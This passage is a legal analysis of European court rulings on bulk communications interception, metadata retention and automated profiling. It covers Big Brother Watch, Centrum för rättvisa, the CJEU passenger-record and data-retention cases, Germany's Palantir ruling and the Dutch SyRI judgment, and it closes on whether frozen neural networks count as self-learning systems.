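This list suits a police wiretap better than a programme that scans traffic for people nobody yet suspects, but the court kept using it for both. In 2008 Britain lost *Liberty v. United Kingdom* over a similar programme because it had not published its procedures for selecting, sharing, storing and destroying what it intercepted. Germany had won its case largely because more of its rules were set out in published law.

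Two rulings after Snowden's disclosures seemed to go further. One was *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), decided by the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights, the panel of 17 judges that hears the most important cases. Russia made mobile phone operators install equipment that gave the security services direct access to all calls. The Grand Chamber held that whoever authorises interception must be able to verify a reasonable suspicion against the person concerned. Russian law required a court order, but Russian judges did not check for suspicion. The Grand Chamber also pointed out that supervisors could not discover unauthorised interceptions, because Russian rules banned the equipment from logging any. A commentary on Just Security, a US law website, observed that bulk programmes by definition ignore individual suspicion, so many European surveillance laws would fail the new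 requirement.

A few weeks later, in *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* (2016), a smaller panel ruled against an anti-terrorism law that let the government monitor virtually anyone in Hungary without a judge's approval. The panel required surveillance to be strictly necessary both for safeguarding democratic institutions in general and for obtaining vital intelligence in the particular operation. Hungarian law did not require anyone to assess this. But the panel also accepted mass monitoring of communications as a natural consequence of modern terrorism, so the ruling left more room for bulk collection than the phrase "strict necessity" suggests.

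### How Britain intercepted communications in bulk

The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights dealt fully with the question of bulk interception in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021). Campaign groups, journalists and human rights organisations had brought three cases after Snowden disclosed Tempora, an operation in which GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, tapped and stored huge volumes of internet traffic. The government would neither confirm nor deny that Tempora existed, but the court used a description of GCHQ's methods that a parliamentary committee had published in 2015.

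Internet traffic travels through about 100,000 channels, called bearers, mostly inside undersea cables. GCHQ ran two processing systems on a small percentage of them. One compared the traffic with selectors for known targets and immediately discarded whatever did not match. The other covered fewer bearers, those GCHQ thought most likely to carry traffic of interest. It filtered out the least promising material and ran complex queries on the rest to produce an index. Analysts could open only the items on that index. Material awaiting these queries stayed in the system for a few days. GCHQ kept metadata for up to several months because analysts used it to piece together previously unknown threats.

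The Secretary of State, a government minister, issued the warrants. They covered "external" communications, meaning those sent or received outside the British Islands. These included much of what people in Britain did on social media or stored in the cloud, and the law also let GCHQ collect purely domestic messages while intercepting external ones.

### Why the court did not forbid it

The European Court of Human Rights held that the decision to run a bulk interception system falls within a state's wide margin of appreciation. It disagreed with ARTICLE 19, which intervened in the case and argued that collecting communications without suspicion is disproportionate in itself. The court reasoned that terrorists, traffickers and hostile states use the internet and know how to avoid detection, and that a state can detect a cyberattack only by looking at digital networks. The margin is narrower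 when the court examines how the state operates the system.

The court also dropped the requirement of reasonable suspicion, because states use bulk interception mainly to find unknown threats.

The judges relied largely on Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation to assess whether bulk interception was necessary. He had studied a great deal of secret material and concluded that no combination of targeted interception, human informants and commercial cyber-defence products could replace the bulk power. The judges had not seen the secret material themselves.

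### The four stages

The court divided bulk interception into four stages:

1. The agency intercepts communications and their metadata and stores them for a time.
2. It applies selectors to the stored material, mostly by automated means.
3. Analysts examine the items that the selectors picked out.
4. The agency keeps the data and uses the results, for example in an intelligence report or by sharing them with another country.

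The British government had argued that no meaningful interference occurs until someone selects a message for examination. The court held that Article 8 applies from the moment of interception and that the intrusion grows at each stage. Intercepting a message and immediately discarding it is not a particularly significant intrusion. Searching can be worse, because a "strong selector" such as an email address singles out one person. The need for safeguards is greatest when an analyst reads someone's messages or studies the data about them. (This ranking assumes that software sorts the messages and people read them, which is no longer true if a language model reads everything.)

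The judges did not accept that metadata is necessarily less sensitive than content. Even if a message is encrypted, its metadata can reveal a person's movements, browsing and social circle, especially when an agency collects it in bulk. Metadata therefore needs the same safeguards as content, although the detailed rules may differ.

### The eight criteria

The court then replaced the six safeguards with eight criteria for bulk interception. National law must clearly define:

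1. the grounds for authorising it
2. the circumstances in which the state may intercept a person's communications
3. the authorisation procedure
4. the procedures for selecting, examining and using the material
5. the precautions for passing the material to others
6. how long interception and storage may last, and when the agency must destroy the material
7. how an independent authority supervises compliance, and what it can do about breaches
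8. how an independent body reviews compliance afterwards, and its powers to deal with breaches.

The list only requires the law to have clear rules on each subject, but elsewhere in the judgment the court explained what some of those rules must contain. A body independent of the government, though not necessarily a court, must authorise the operation, knowing its purpose and the bearers likely to be involved. The authorisation must at least name the categories of selectors. Before analysts use a selector linked to an identifiable person, someone else in the agency must check their written reasons. An independent authority must supervise each stage, and anyone who suspects interception must have an effective remedy.

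The court calls these checks "end-to-end safeguards". It decides whether they are adequate by making a "global assessment" of the whole system, in which a strong safeguard can make up for a weak one.

### What was wrong with the British system

All 17 judges found a violation of Article 8. The court named three fundamental defects:

- A minister authorised the interception, when an independent body should have done so.
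- Applications for warrants did not state the categories of selectors.
- Analysts could use selectors linked to an individual without prior approval inside the agency. They had to record their reasons, but nobody checked them beforehand.

Each warrant came with a ministerial certificate that should have limited what analysts could read, but the certificates were too general to limit this much. One simply allowed analysts to examine material providing intelligence on terrorism.

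The court accepted the broad grounds for interception and praised the commissioner who inspected the agencies and the tribunal that heard complaints, but it did not think their oversight made up for the three defects. Britain could fix the defects with better legislation and procedures, and the ruling did not require GCHQ to tap fewer cables or collect fewer messages.

According to its press release *UK surveillance regime* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights also found that Britain had violated freedom of expression, partly because no independent body had to approve searches aimed at journalists. The court found Britain's rules for obtaining metadata from telecommunications companies unlawful too. However, it accepted, by twelve votes to five, the rules under which British agencies requested intercepted material from foreign partners such as the NSA.

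By then Parliament had replaced the old statute with the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which the court did not rule on. Under the new act a minister still issues the warrant, but a judicial commissioner must approve it. Ni Loideain (2021), in *Not So Grand*, doubted that this "double lock" amounts to independent authorisation. The objection is debatable, since a commissioner can refuse a warrant. Much depends on how closely commissioners examine the minister's reasons.

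### Sweden's better system also failed

On the same day, the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights decided *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* (2021), a case brought by a Stockholm foundation that litigates against the state. Sweden's signals intelligence agency needs a permit from a special Foreign Intelligence Court, which hears a representative who argues for privacy. An inspectorate led by current or former judges then gives the agency access to the cables and supervises its work, according to the Court's *Insufficient safeguards in bulk signals-intelligence gathering risked arbitrariness and abuse* (2021).

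The judges approved of most of this, especially the prior authorisation by a court, but found a violation by fifteen votes to two because of three gaps. The first, which the court thought fairly minor, was the lack of a clear rule on destroying intercepted material that contained no personal data. The other two were more serious. Swedish law did not require the agency to consider people's privacy before sending material to foreign partners, so it could pass on very intrusive information of little intelligence value. People who complained also had no effective review, because the inspectorate that handled their complaints might have to judge its own earlier decisions and told them only that it had investigated.

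| | United Kingdom | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | By a minister (defect) | By a special court |
| Selectors | Categories missing from warrants, and no prior check on those linked to individuals (defects) | Covered by the court's prior approval |
| Sharing with foreign partners | Adequate rules | No duty to consider privacy (defect) |
| Complaints | Tribunal with power to quash warrants and order destruction | Inspectorate that gave no reasons (defect) |

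Britain lacked Sweden's system of authorisation, while Sweden lacked Britain's complaints tribunal and rules on sharing. The court cited the British tribunal as proof that a state can review complaints properly and still maintain secrecy. A state with all three safeguards would probably satisfy the court, however many messages it collected.

### The charge that safeguards have replaced limits

Three of the court's own judges, Lemmens, Vehabović and Bošnjak, made this criticism first, in *Big Brother Watch*. They agreed that Britain had violated Article 8 but objected to the global assessment, arguing that a safeguard is no longer a minimum if a state can compensate for missing it. They also thought interception was a serious intrusion from the start, because it puts the messages of perhaps millions of people in the state's hands. Before any search aimed at an identified person, they wanted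 the agency to show some link between that person and a specific threat and to get approval from a judge or other independent body. They thought internal approval wasn't enough because a colleague may find it hard to judge the request impartially.

Judge Pinto de Albuquerque criticised the evidence because the British government had not told the court how many selectors it used, how precise they were or how many bearers it tapped, and the court had not insisted on this information. He thought the government's case amounted to "trust us". He also found its argument about suspicion circular: bulk interception could not require suspicion because it was untargeted, and it was untargeted because it did not require suspicion.

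Academics and campaigners also criticised the court. Ni Loideain wrote that it had reduced minimum standards to little more than best practice. Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, welcomed the finding against Britain but spoke of a "missed opportunity" to go further (Euronews, 2021).

Duroy and Scheinin (2026) make this criticism in the most detail in *National Security as Exception*. Scheinin is a former UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism. They argue that the court now examines only whether a surveillance law is detailed enough, and lets the state that wants the surveillance decide whether it is necessary and proportionate. In their view, the court should first decide whether the surveillance invades the essence of privacy and, if it does not, measure the security benefit and the harm and compare them. They searched both 2021 judgments for the word "proportionality"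 and found that the court, in its own assessment, used it only to describe something national authorities had to consider.

Duroy and Scheinin also question the evidence that bulk interception works. They argue that in at least four of the six short accounts of successful use in the Independent Reviewer's 2015 report, the agencies already had a suspicion and used the bulk data to pursue it. If they are right, the cases show that bulk data helps agencies investigate known suspects, but not that it helps them find unknown ones, which was the court's main reason for allowing bulk interception.

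The court addressed necessity by accepting the reviewer's conclusion that no alternative would do, but it did not test that conclusion or compare the benefit with the harm. If the court judged the network of number-plate cameras in the same way, it would ask who approves the list of stolen cars and who inspects the searches, but not how many stolen cars the network finds.

### Whether the safeguards constrain anyone

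Defenders of the court can reply that rules on authorisation and inspection change what agencies do. In 2016 Britain's Interception of Communications Commissioner, who had to be a former senior judge, inspected all nine agencies with interception powers. According to *Big Brother Watch*, his office examined 970 warrants, 61 per cent of those in force at the end of the year. Inspectors read analysts' reasons for adding selectors and interviewed staff, and agencies had two months to report what they had done about the recommendations. Most of these warrants were presumably for targeted interception, and the figures do not show how often an inspection stopped a search.

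The tribunal's effects are easier to see. When ten human rights organisations challenged British surveillance, the tribunal examined the agencies' secret internal rules and had the government disclose some of them. The government then added a chapter on requests to foreign agencies to its public code of practice. In January 2023 the tribunal also ruled that MI5, the domestic security service, had unlawfully kept people's data for years because it had not followed the rules on retention and deletion. That ruling supports both sides, since an outside body caught the failure, but only after it had gone on for a long time.

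David Anderson, on whose findings as Independent Reviewer the Strasbourg court relied, defends the court's influence in *National Security and Human Rights* (2024). He argues that the accountability the Convention demands protects liberty and builds public trust in the security services, and that human rights law "has done little to hamper the fight against terrorism". He was not discussing bulk interception in particular, and a critic might read the remark as an admission that the limits are weak.

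The safeguards seem to limit how analysts search and what they keep. The critics are largely right that they do much less to limit how much a state collects.

### The EU court and stored metadata

EU law affects surveillance mainly through companies, because it regulates how they handle their customers' data. Data retention laws require telephone and internet companies to store metadata about all their customers in case the authorities want it later. From 2006, the EU required companies to keep this metadata for between six months and two years.

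In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU Court of Justice annulled the directive that required telecom companies to retain data about their customers' communications. The court found the directive disproportionate because it covered practically everyone in Europe, including people with no connection to serious crime, and did not adequately limit who could see the data. However, the court did not think the directive damaged the essence of the right to privacy, since companies did not store the content of communications.

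The court extended this reasoning to national laws in *Tele2* (2016), which concerned Sweden and the United Kingdom. A state may not order general and indiscriminate retention, but to fight serious crime it may make companies keep data about particular groups or places if objective evidence justifies it. A court or independent body must normally approve access to the data beforehand.

In *Privacy International*, decided on 6 October 2020, the EU Court of Justice held that EU law forbids states from requiring the general and indiscriminate transmission of metadata to intelligence agencies, even for national security. The case concerned a British power to make companies hand over metadata in bulk. Several governments had argued that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The court rejected that argument, holding that EU law applies when a state imposes such a duty on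 a company.

On the same day, however, the court allowed a large exception in *La Quadrature du Net*, which concerned French and Belgian law. When a state faces a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable", it may order companies to retain everyone's metadata. The order must have a time limit, which the state can extend, and must be open to review by a court or independent body. The judges also let states require general retention of IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, to fight serious crime. They set separate conditions for automated analysis of metadata.

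Duroy and Scheinin go too far in regarding this as the point at which the EU court gave up its principled opposition to mass surveillance. In 2022 the court rejected a German data retention law because it covered nearly everyone and wasn't confined to threats to national security, even though it required companies to keep location data for only four weeks and other metadata for only ten.

The court relaxed its position on IP addresses again in April 2024, in a second *La Quadrature du Net* ruling, which concerned a French authority that pursues illegal file-sharing. States may now require general retention of IP addresses to fight any kind of crime, if companies keep them strictly separate from other data. In most cases the authority can look up the customer behind an address without a judge's prior approval. The court reasoned that some online offenders would otherwise be impossible to identify,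 and that the intrusion need not be serious if nobody can use the address to draw precise conclusions about a customer's private life. The ruling makes it harder to stay anonymous online, and the remaining protection depends heavily on whether companies actually separate the data.

### Where the two courts disagree

| Question | Strasbourg | Luxembourg |
|---|---|---|
| Does blanket collection need a specific threat? | No, looking for unknown threats is enough | Yes, for general retention of metadata on national security grounds |
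| May it serve to fight crime? | Yes, if serious crime is a defined ground and the safeguards suffice | No, except for IP addresses and basic identity data |
| May authorities have general access to content? | Bulk interception of content is possible with end-to-end safeguards | No, this breaches the essence of privacy |
| Which surveillance does the ruling cover? | Any by the 46 member states | That which EU states carry out by placing duties on companies |

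The EU court's position on content comes from *Schrems* (2015), a case about transfers of personal data to the United States. The court's stricter rules on retention generally do not apply when an intelligence agency taps a cable itself and imposes no duty on a company. The Convention and national law then have to set the limits. An EU state may therefore need to show a serious threat before it makes a phone company keep everyone's metadata, but not before its own agency intercepts the same metadata in transit.

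Norway, which is not in the EU, urged the Strasbourg court in *Big Brother Watch* not to adopt the EU court's concepts. It objected in particular to the strict necessity test, although the Strasbourg court had itself used similar wording in *Szabó*.

The two courts have since moved closer. Duroy and Scheinin blame the Strasbourg court's influence for the weaker protection in EU law. The timing counts against part of that explanation, since the EU court created its national security exception seven months before Strasbourg's Grand Chamber ruled. Strasbourg's 2018 judgments in the British and Swedish cases may have encouraged the exception, but so may resistance from governments that had been slow to comply with *Tele2*.

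### Strasbourg rulings since 2021

The Strasbourg court has found several more violations since then. In *Ekimdzhiev v. Bulgaria* (2022), it ruled against both Bulgaria's secret surveillance and its retention of communications data. The court considered how officials applied the law as well as what the law said, which partly answers the complaint about checklists.

*Wieder and Guarnieri v. United Kingdom* (2023) concerned two people living outside Britain who suspected that GCHQ had intercepted their communications. The British government argued that it owed them no duty under the Convention. According to Computer Weekly's *GCHQ breached privacy rights of IT professional and security researcher*, the court replied that nobody would seriously suggest that a search of someone's home falls outside a state's jurisdiction because the owner is abroad. The interference took place in Britain, so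 the Convention applied. Privacy International's *Judgment says that UK cannot digitally spy on people outside its borders* explains that the court then found a violation on the basis of its 2021 ruling. European law thus rejects the kind of territorial argument that the United States makes under the Covenant, at least where a state's agency intercepts the messages on that state's territory.

*Podchasov v. Russia* (February 2024) came closest to setting an absolute limit. Russian law required internet messaging services to store all users' messages for six months and metadata for a year, and to help the security services decrypt the messages. A Telegram user challenged the law. The court held that a law giving the authorities access to the content of communications "on a generalised basis and without sufficient safeguards" impairs the very essence of the right to private life. It also found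 the duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages disproportionate, because it could weaken encryption for every user.

Duroy and Scheinin welcome the ruling because it recognises this inviolable core. But the words "without sufficient safeguards" leave open whether a better Russian law could have passed. Duroy and Scheinin also find the ruling hard to reconcile with those of 2021, and suspect that the court trusts western governments but distrusts Russia and Hungary. They suggest that the earlier cases mainly concerned metadata, but the British system intercepted content too, and the court examined that at length. A better distinction is that GCHQ discarded most of what it intercepted within days, whereas Russia had companies keep every message for months and gave the security services direct access. The suspicion of unequal treatment is still reasonable. Although Britain and Sweden both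 lost, the court accepted their governments' accounts of how useful the systems were, but it had demanded that Hungary give practical examples of effective supervision.

Two other rulings of 2024 brought Strasbourg closer to the EU court on data retention. In *Škoberne v. Slovenia* (February), the court found a violation where prosecutors had used stored telephone data against a judge accused of taking bribes. Slovenian law had made companies keep such data about everyone without limiting retention to what was necessary. A lawyer and four campaigners and academics brought *Pietrzak and Bychawska-Siniarska v. Poland* (May) because they suspected that the Polish authorities had watched them. The court found separate violations in the rules on secret surveillance by the police and other services, the blanket retention of communications data, and an anti-terrorism law. Polish companies had to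 keep everyone's metadata for a year, and the authorities could consult it without adequate independent control.

In 2026 the European Court of Human Rights applied the same demand for safeguards to other forms of secret intelligence gathering. *Szelényi and Others v. Hungary* (2026) condemned rules under which Hungary secretly tested the integrity of certain state employees without discriminating between them. Vassileva's *Green Alliance v. Bulgaria* (2026) reports that two weeks later the court unanimously found that Bulgaria lacked effective guarantees against abuse when its secret services placed undercover agents in organisations and professions. In April, *Kanev and Bulgarian Helsinki Committee v. Bulgaria* (2026) found a further violation because the national security agency had refused to disclose whether it had gathered information. None of the three cases concerned bulk interception,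 so the eight criteria of 2021 still govern it.

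## European rulings on automated profiling and data mining

The eight criteria of 2021 regulate how a state collects communications and who supervises the searches. They contain little about what software may do with data that a state already holds. The EU Court of Justice has ruled on that in cases about air passengers and metadata, Germany's Constitutional Court in a case about police databases, and a Dutch court in a case about welfare fraud. These courts allowed automated analysis in principle but attached conditions, some of which will be hard for modern AI systems to meet.

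### Air passengers and the margin of error

When someone books a flight, the airline creates a passenger name record (PNR) with the itinerary, contact and payment details, baggage information and any staff remarks. In 2014 the EU and Canada signed an agreement under which airlines would send Canada the records of everyone flying between the two. Before each plane landed, Canadian software would compare the records with databases and with "pre-established models and criteria", which are in effect profiles of suspicious travel. The European Parliament asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether the Charter allowed this.

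The CJEU's *Opinion 1/15* (2017) approved the screening of every passenger but rejected several parts of the EU's agreement with Canada. The court reasoned that Canada wanted to find dangerous people whom its authorities did not yet know, and that exempting some travellers or places of origin would have shown others how to avoid the check. It also noted that everyone entering Canada has to pass border control. The court accepted a Canadian figure of 178 arrests among 28 million travellers in a year as evidence that screening works, but did not ask how many of those people the police would have caught without the software.

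The court set stricter requirements for the software itself. The French government and the European Commission had conceded that the screening makes some errors, because nobody verifies the records and the profiles are generalisations. The court therefore required specific, reliable and non-discriminatory models that pick out people who might be under a "reasonable suspicion" of terrorism or serious transnational crime. An official must re-examine every positive result before the authorities act against a passenger. The EU and Canada should also check the models in their joint reviews of the agreement, using statistics and international research.

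Airlines could not send sensitive data, such as information about religion, ethnic origin or health. The court reasoned that it would infringe the Charter to treat such a trait as relevant regardless of what the traveller had done. The court also found that Canada had no good reason to keep the records of people who had aroused no suspicion by the time they left the country. But it let Canada use passengers' records to test its models and define new ones, much as machine learning builds a model from old records.

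### Scanning everyone's metadata

Three years later, in *La Quadrature du Net*, the court applied similar conditions to telephone and internet use. French law let the government require telecommunications companies to run software that searched all customers' metadata for signs of a terrorist threat. The software did not identify anyone at first, and the authorities could ask for a name only after a match. The court still considered this a particularly serious interference, because the search covered every user, including people with no link to terrorism.

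The court allowed such analysis on much the same terms as the general retention of metadata. There must be a serious present or foreseeable threat to national security, a time limit and independent review. The 2017 requirements for reliable models and human re-examination also apply. The state must publish general information about the analysis and notify people it has singled out for closer examination once notifying them no longer endangers its work.

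The condition is therefore much stricter for metadata than for data on passengers flying to Canada. People expect to be checked at a border but not when they phone a doctor. But a government may be able to meet the condition for years. In April 2021 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, accepted that the country faced such a threat, and that July Parliament made the power to use these algorithms permanent.

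### Criteria fixed in advance

The CJEU returned to passenger records in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). A Belgian human rights organisation had challenged the national law implementing a 2016 EU directive. Under the directive, each member state has a passenger information unit whose software compares records with databases and "pre-determined criteria". A staff member then reviews each match and decides whether to pass it to the police or another authority. The court upheld the directive, but only by interpreting it very narrowly.

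The directive let the units search "relevant" databases without saying which ones. The court limited the units to databases of people or objects that the authorities are looking for or have placed under alert. Otherwise a state could have used an airline booking to search its intelligence files and build a detailed profile of someone merely because she intended to fly. The court also ruled that a state may screen all flights within the EU only when it faces a genuine and present or foreseeable terrorist threat. At other times it must select particular routes, travel patterns or airports.

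The court read the word "pre-determined" as ruling out self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weighting "without human intervention or review".

The court's main reason was that AI is opaque, so it may be impossible to find out why a program flagged a particular passenger. The employee reviewing the match has to decide whether there is a reasonable suspicion. If the software gives no intelligible reason, he can only start the assessment again or trust the result. If a passenger suspects that the system flagged her because of her religion, neither she nor a judge can confirm it unless someone can establish what the system relied on. Her right to an effective remedy under Article 47 of the Charter then gives her very little protection. Biltgen (2024), a judge of the court, observed in the speech *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions*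 that such technologies require an "increasing degree of blind trust" from both the officials who use them and the people affected.

The authorities do not have to show a passenger the criteria at the first stage, but they must make sure she understands how the criteria and the program work, so that she can decide whether to go to court. If she does, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the program works. The passenger must be able to examine them too, unless state security is at stake.

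The court also prohibited indirect discrimination. A criterion such as "pays cash for a one-way ticket to Istanbul" mentions neither ethnicity nor religion but could put people of Turkish origin at a particular disadvantage. The units should look at how people behave when they prepare for and make a journey, and their criteria must cover exonerating as well as incriminating circumstances. Staff need clear rules for reviewing matches, and each unit must keep records so that supervisors can check its work.

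This reasoning interprets one directive on air travel, but the argument about remedies rests on the Charter and could apply wherever EU law does. Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law website, has already applied it to visa applications, where the Dutch data protection authority had questioned the foreign ministry's use of profiling.

### What the police in Hesse joined together

Airlines produce passenger records in a fairly uniform format, and the directive specifies what the authorities may use them for. Police databases are much messier because officers have filled them over many years for many purposes. In 2017 the German state of Hesse bought Gotham, a data analysis platform from the US company Palantir, and ran it under the name hessenDATA. In 2018 Hesse's parliament passed a law to authorise what the police were already doing. Hamburg adopted almost the same wording in 2019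 but had not yet used the power when Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on both laws.

The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Judgment of the First Senate of 16 February 2023* (2023) describes how the platform automatically imported three police databases, which held law enforcement data, the files on all police cases, and data stored for future investigations. The platform also drew on phone metadata, material extracted from seized phones and the internal messages of the Hesse police. Some of the metadata came from queries that list the phones connected to a particular mast, and each query produced around 100,000 items. Officers could ask for data from other states, the federal authorities or abroad, and could add data from social networks if a court had ordered it.

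The case files alone covered a huge number of people, including witnesses, people who had reported a crime and people involved in traffic accidents. The judges asked Hesse how it made sure that each item in these files was relevant to preventing serious crime. The interior ministry replied that relevance could never be ruled out, and that nobody in the files was "uninvolved" in the police sense. About 2,100 people had access to hessenDATA, and they used it in around 14,000 cases a year. In 12,000 of these cases, the police were trying to prevent possible crimes and did not have to show any specific danger.

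Hesse's government defended the system by pointing to the murders by the NSU, a neo-Nazi group whose killings in several German states the police had failed to connect, partly because information did not reach the right people. The court accepted that preventing serious crime was a legitimate aim. In two sentences, it also found the software suitable, because it helped to achieve that aim, and necessary, because no milder measure would work as well. The case therefore depended on proportionality in the narrow sense.

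### Why linking lawfully held data is a new interference

German law already had a rule for reusing data. The police may generally use data again for the purpose for which they collected it. If they want to use intrusively obtained data for a new purpose, they must ask whether the constitution would allow them to collect it again for that purpose by similar means. On this view, hessenDATA would have been lawful if every item in it complied with the rule. (In practice the police did not label the items with their origin, so nobody could have checked.)

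The court held that the rule was insufficient because it came from a time when people did most of the linking and could discover only a limited amount. Software may infer connections from correlations alone and produce profiles of a person's movements, behaviour and relationships that no officer could put together by hand. Some of this is new information that no authority ever collected. The analysis is therefore a separate interference with the right to control one's own data, and it needs a separate justification even if the police obtained every item lawfully.

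The court assesses a law by what it permits, so it also rejected the argument by Hesse and Hamburg that their police neither wanted to use the full range of powers nor had the technology to do so. Both laws were so broad that they would have allowed data mining, self-learning systems and computer-generated scores of how dangerous someone is. Hamburg had replaced the word "analysis" with "interpretation" to exclude such uses, but the judges saw no real difference between the two terms.

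### How data and method set the threshold

The seriousness of the interference depends mainly on what data the police may use and how they may analyse it. More data makes it more serious, especially if the data includes bystanders, biometrics or material from covert surveillance. The least serious method is a simple comparison, such as checking number plates against a list of stolen cars. Searching millions of plate readings for unusual driving patterns is far more serious, because the police have no particular person in mind and the suspicion arises from the software's analysis. A search for dangerous places is generally less serious than one about people, and using a machine to assess how much danger a named person poses is particularly serious.

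If the interference is serious, the police must be protecting a particularly weighty interest, such as life, liberty or the security of the state, from an "identifiable danger". To establish that danger, they need specific facts, not just general experience of crime, that show what kind of incident may occur within a foreseeable time and point to particular people who may be involved. If the interference is less serious, the law may require an identifiable danger to a less important interest, or allow the analysis without an identifiable danger but only to protect particularly weighty interests. If the software finds only what officers could realistically have found by slower manual work, the ordinary rule on reusing data may be enough.

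Under the German ruling, a parliament can choose between a strict threshold for a powerful system and a lower threshold for a limited one. If it chooses the lower threshold, the statute itself must limit the data and methods and expressly exclude self-learning systems. Where the strict threshold is met, the police may use self-learning systems if special safeguards make up for the difficulty of checking them. On this point, the German ruling is more permissive than the EU ruling on passenger records.

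Both laws had allowed analysis to prevent listed crimes without requiring an identifiable danger. The court declared Hamburg's provision void and gave Hesse until 30 September 2023 to replace its own. Until then, the Hesse police could use the software for prevention only if specific facts suggested that someone had committed a particularly serious crime and that similar crimes threatening life, limb or the state would follow. They also had to give written reasons in each case and leave out data from phone tapping, undercover officers and similar sources. The judges did not examine the separate power to avert a danger, or whether existing oversight was adequate for AI, because the complainants had not argued these points well enough.

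### Palantir in Germany since the ruling

The ruling set out how German states could write a lawful statute, and several then adopted or amended laws on police data analysis. Hesse changed its law in 2023. Bavaria authorised a system called VeRA, also based on Gotham, and Baden-Württemberg's parliament passed a law on automated analysis in November 2025. According to the Bayerischer Landtag, Bavaria's parliament, the state's contract with Palantir lets the federal government and every state police force order the software without running their own tender, although each decides whether to do so.

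The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a German civil rights organisation that supported the first case, says the new laws in Hesse, Bavaria and elsewhere do not meet the court's requirements, and it has lodged further complaints. Moini filed one of these, *Verfassungsbeschwerde* (2025), against the Bavarian provision on behalf of eight people. heise's *Constitutional complaint against Palantir deployment in Bavaria* reports the GFF's objection that VeRA searches immense amounts of data and makes connections between them.

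In March 2026, while Hesse's amended law was still before the Constitutional Court, the Chaos Computer Club sent the court a written opinion. The club is a German hackers' association whose experts had also spoken in the first case. *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx, 2026) objects to vague provisions that leave the methods open. It also discusses whether outsiders can audit the software and whether the police could avoid depending on its supplier. The objection about methods is the most awkward for Hesse because leaving them open was one of the old law's main defects.

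### Scoring welfare claimants in the Netherlands

The Dutch government used SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) to look for people who might be defrauding the benefit or tax authorities. The law allowed it to combine 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, property, debts, education and health insurance. Software replaced the names with codes and compared the records with a risk model. Government analysts then examined the matches and decided whom to report as worth investigating. The government kept the model secret and did not tell people that SyRI had flagged them.

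Seven parties sued the Netherlands over SyRI, a system that combined government data to detect fraud, according to ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor de Mensenrechten et al. v. The Netherlands*. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) reports that they won. The judges agreed that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and did not rule out combining government data to do it, but they found that the legislation failed to strike a fair balance under Article 8 of the Convention. The state said that SyRI used a simple decision tree and no self-learning, but the court could not verify this because the state would not disclose the model. People also could not defend themselves against a risk report they did not know about, and the law allowed so many kinds of data that it was hard to think of any it excluded.

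The government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. The court saw a risk that the system would make connections based on prejudice, for instance about people with low incomes or a migration background, and found that nobody could check whether it did. The American Society of International Law reports that Philip Alston, then the UN special rapporteur on extreme poverty, had warned the judges of threats to human rights "in particular for the poorest in society".

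The government did not appeal, and the ruling ended the use of SyRI. The decision came from a court of first instance and binds no other country, but it is useful evidence of what Article 8 requires because the European Court of Human Rights has not yet decided a comparable case about risk scoring.

### The conditions these rulings share

| Condition | EU Court of Justice | German Constitutional Court | Hague District Court |
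|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | For metadata, a serious threat to national security; for flights into or out of the EU, the journey itself is enough | An identifiable danger, unless the law strictly limits data and methods | Fighting fraud is a sufficient aim; no threshold of suspicion set |
| Scope | Passenger records may be compared only with lists of people or objects sought or under alert | The more data and the more open the search, the stricter the threshold | 17 broad categories of data were too many without better safeguards |
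| Explainability | The passenger must understand how the criteria work, and a judge must be able to examine them | Supervisors must be able to find and correct errors | A secret risk model fails because nobody can verify it |
| Human review | An official re-examines every match before anyone acts on it | Officers give written reasons for each analysis; machine scoring of people makes the interference more serious | Analysts already reviewed matches, which did not save the law |
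| Discrimination | Neither direct nor indirect | Safeguards needed against biased data and results | Use in poor districts created a risk that the state had not ruled out |

The three courts agree most clearly that someone outside the agency must be able to check how the system reached its results. They differ most on when a state may use such a system. The German court requires facts about a particular danger before the police may use a powerful system, while the EU court lets a state screen every passenger arriving from outside the EU.

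Human review is the easiest condition to satisfy on paper, because an official who confirms every match in ten seconds is technically reviewing it. The EU court dealt with a similar problem in *SCHUFA* (2023), a data protection case, where it held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank that receives it relies heavily on it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), after a phone company refused a woman a contract, it added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a system used their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. These rulings concern companies, and the police have their own data protection rules, but a police force whose staff accept almost every match would struggle to explain why the same reasoning should not apply to it.

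None of the three courts seriously tested whether the software worked. The EU court accepted an arrest figure, and the German court largely accepted the government's account. All three were much stricter about the method than about the benefit, as the European Court of Human Rights was with bulk interception. The EU's AI Act has since banned predicting crime from profiling alone.

### Whether the ban covers a frozen neural network

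The 2022 ruling leaves unclear how much AI its ban on self-learning systems covers. A neural network learns by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until its output fits a set of examples. Developers then usually freeze the weights, so the system does not change while people use it. The court did not specify whether such a system counts as self-learning.

A government that wants to use a frozen neural network can rely on the court's wording. The court described systems that change their criteria "without human intervention or review", and a frozen network does not change its criteria. People choose its training data, test it and approve each new version. Its weights are set before the passenger books a flight, so in that sense they are "pre-determined". The government could also cite *Opinion 1/15*, where the court allowed Canada to define new models from passengers'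 records.

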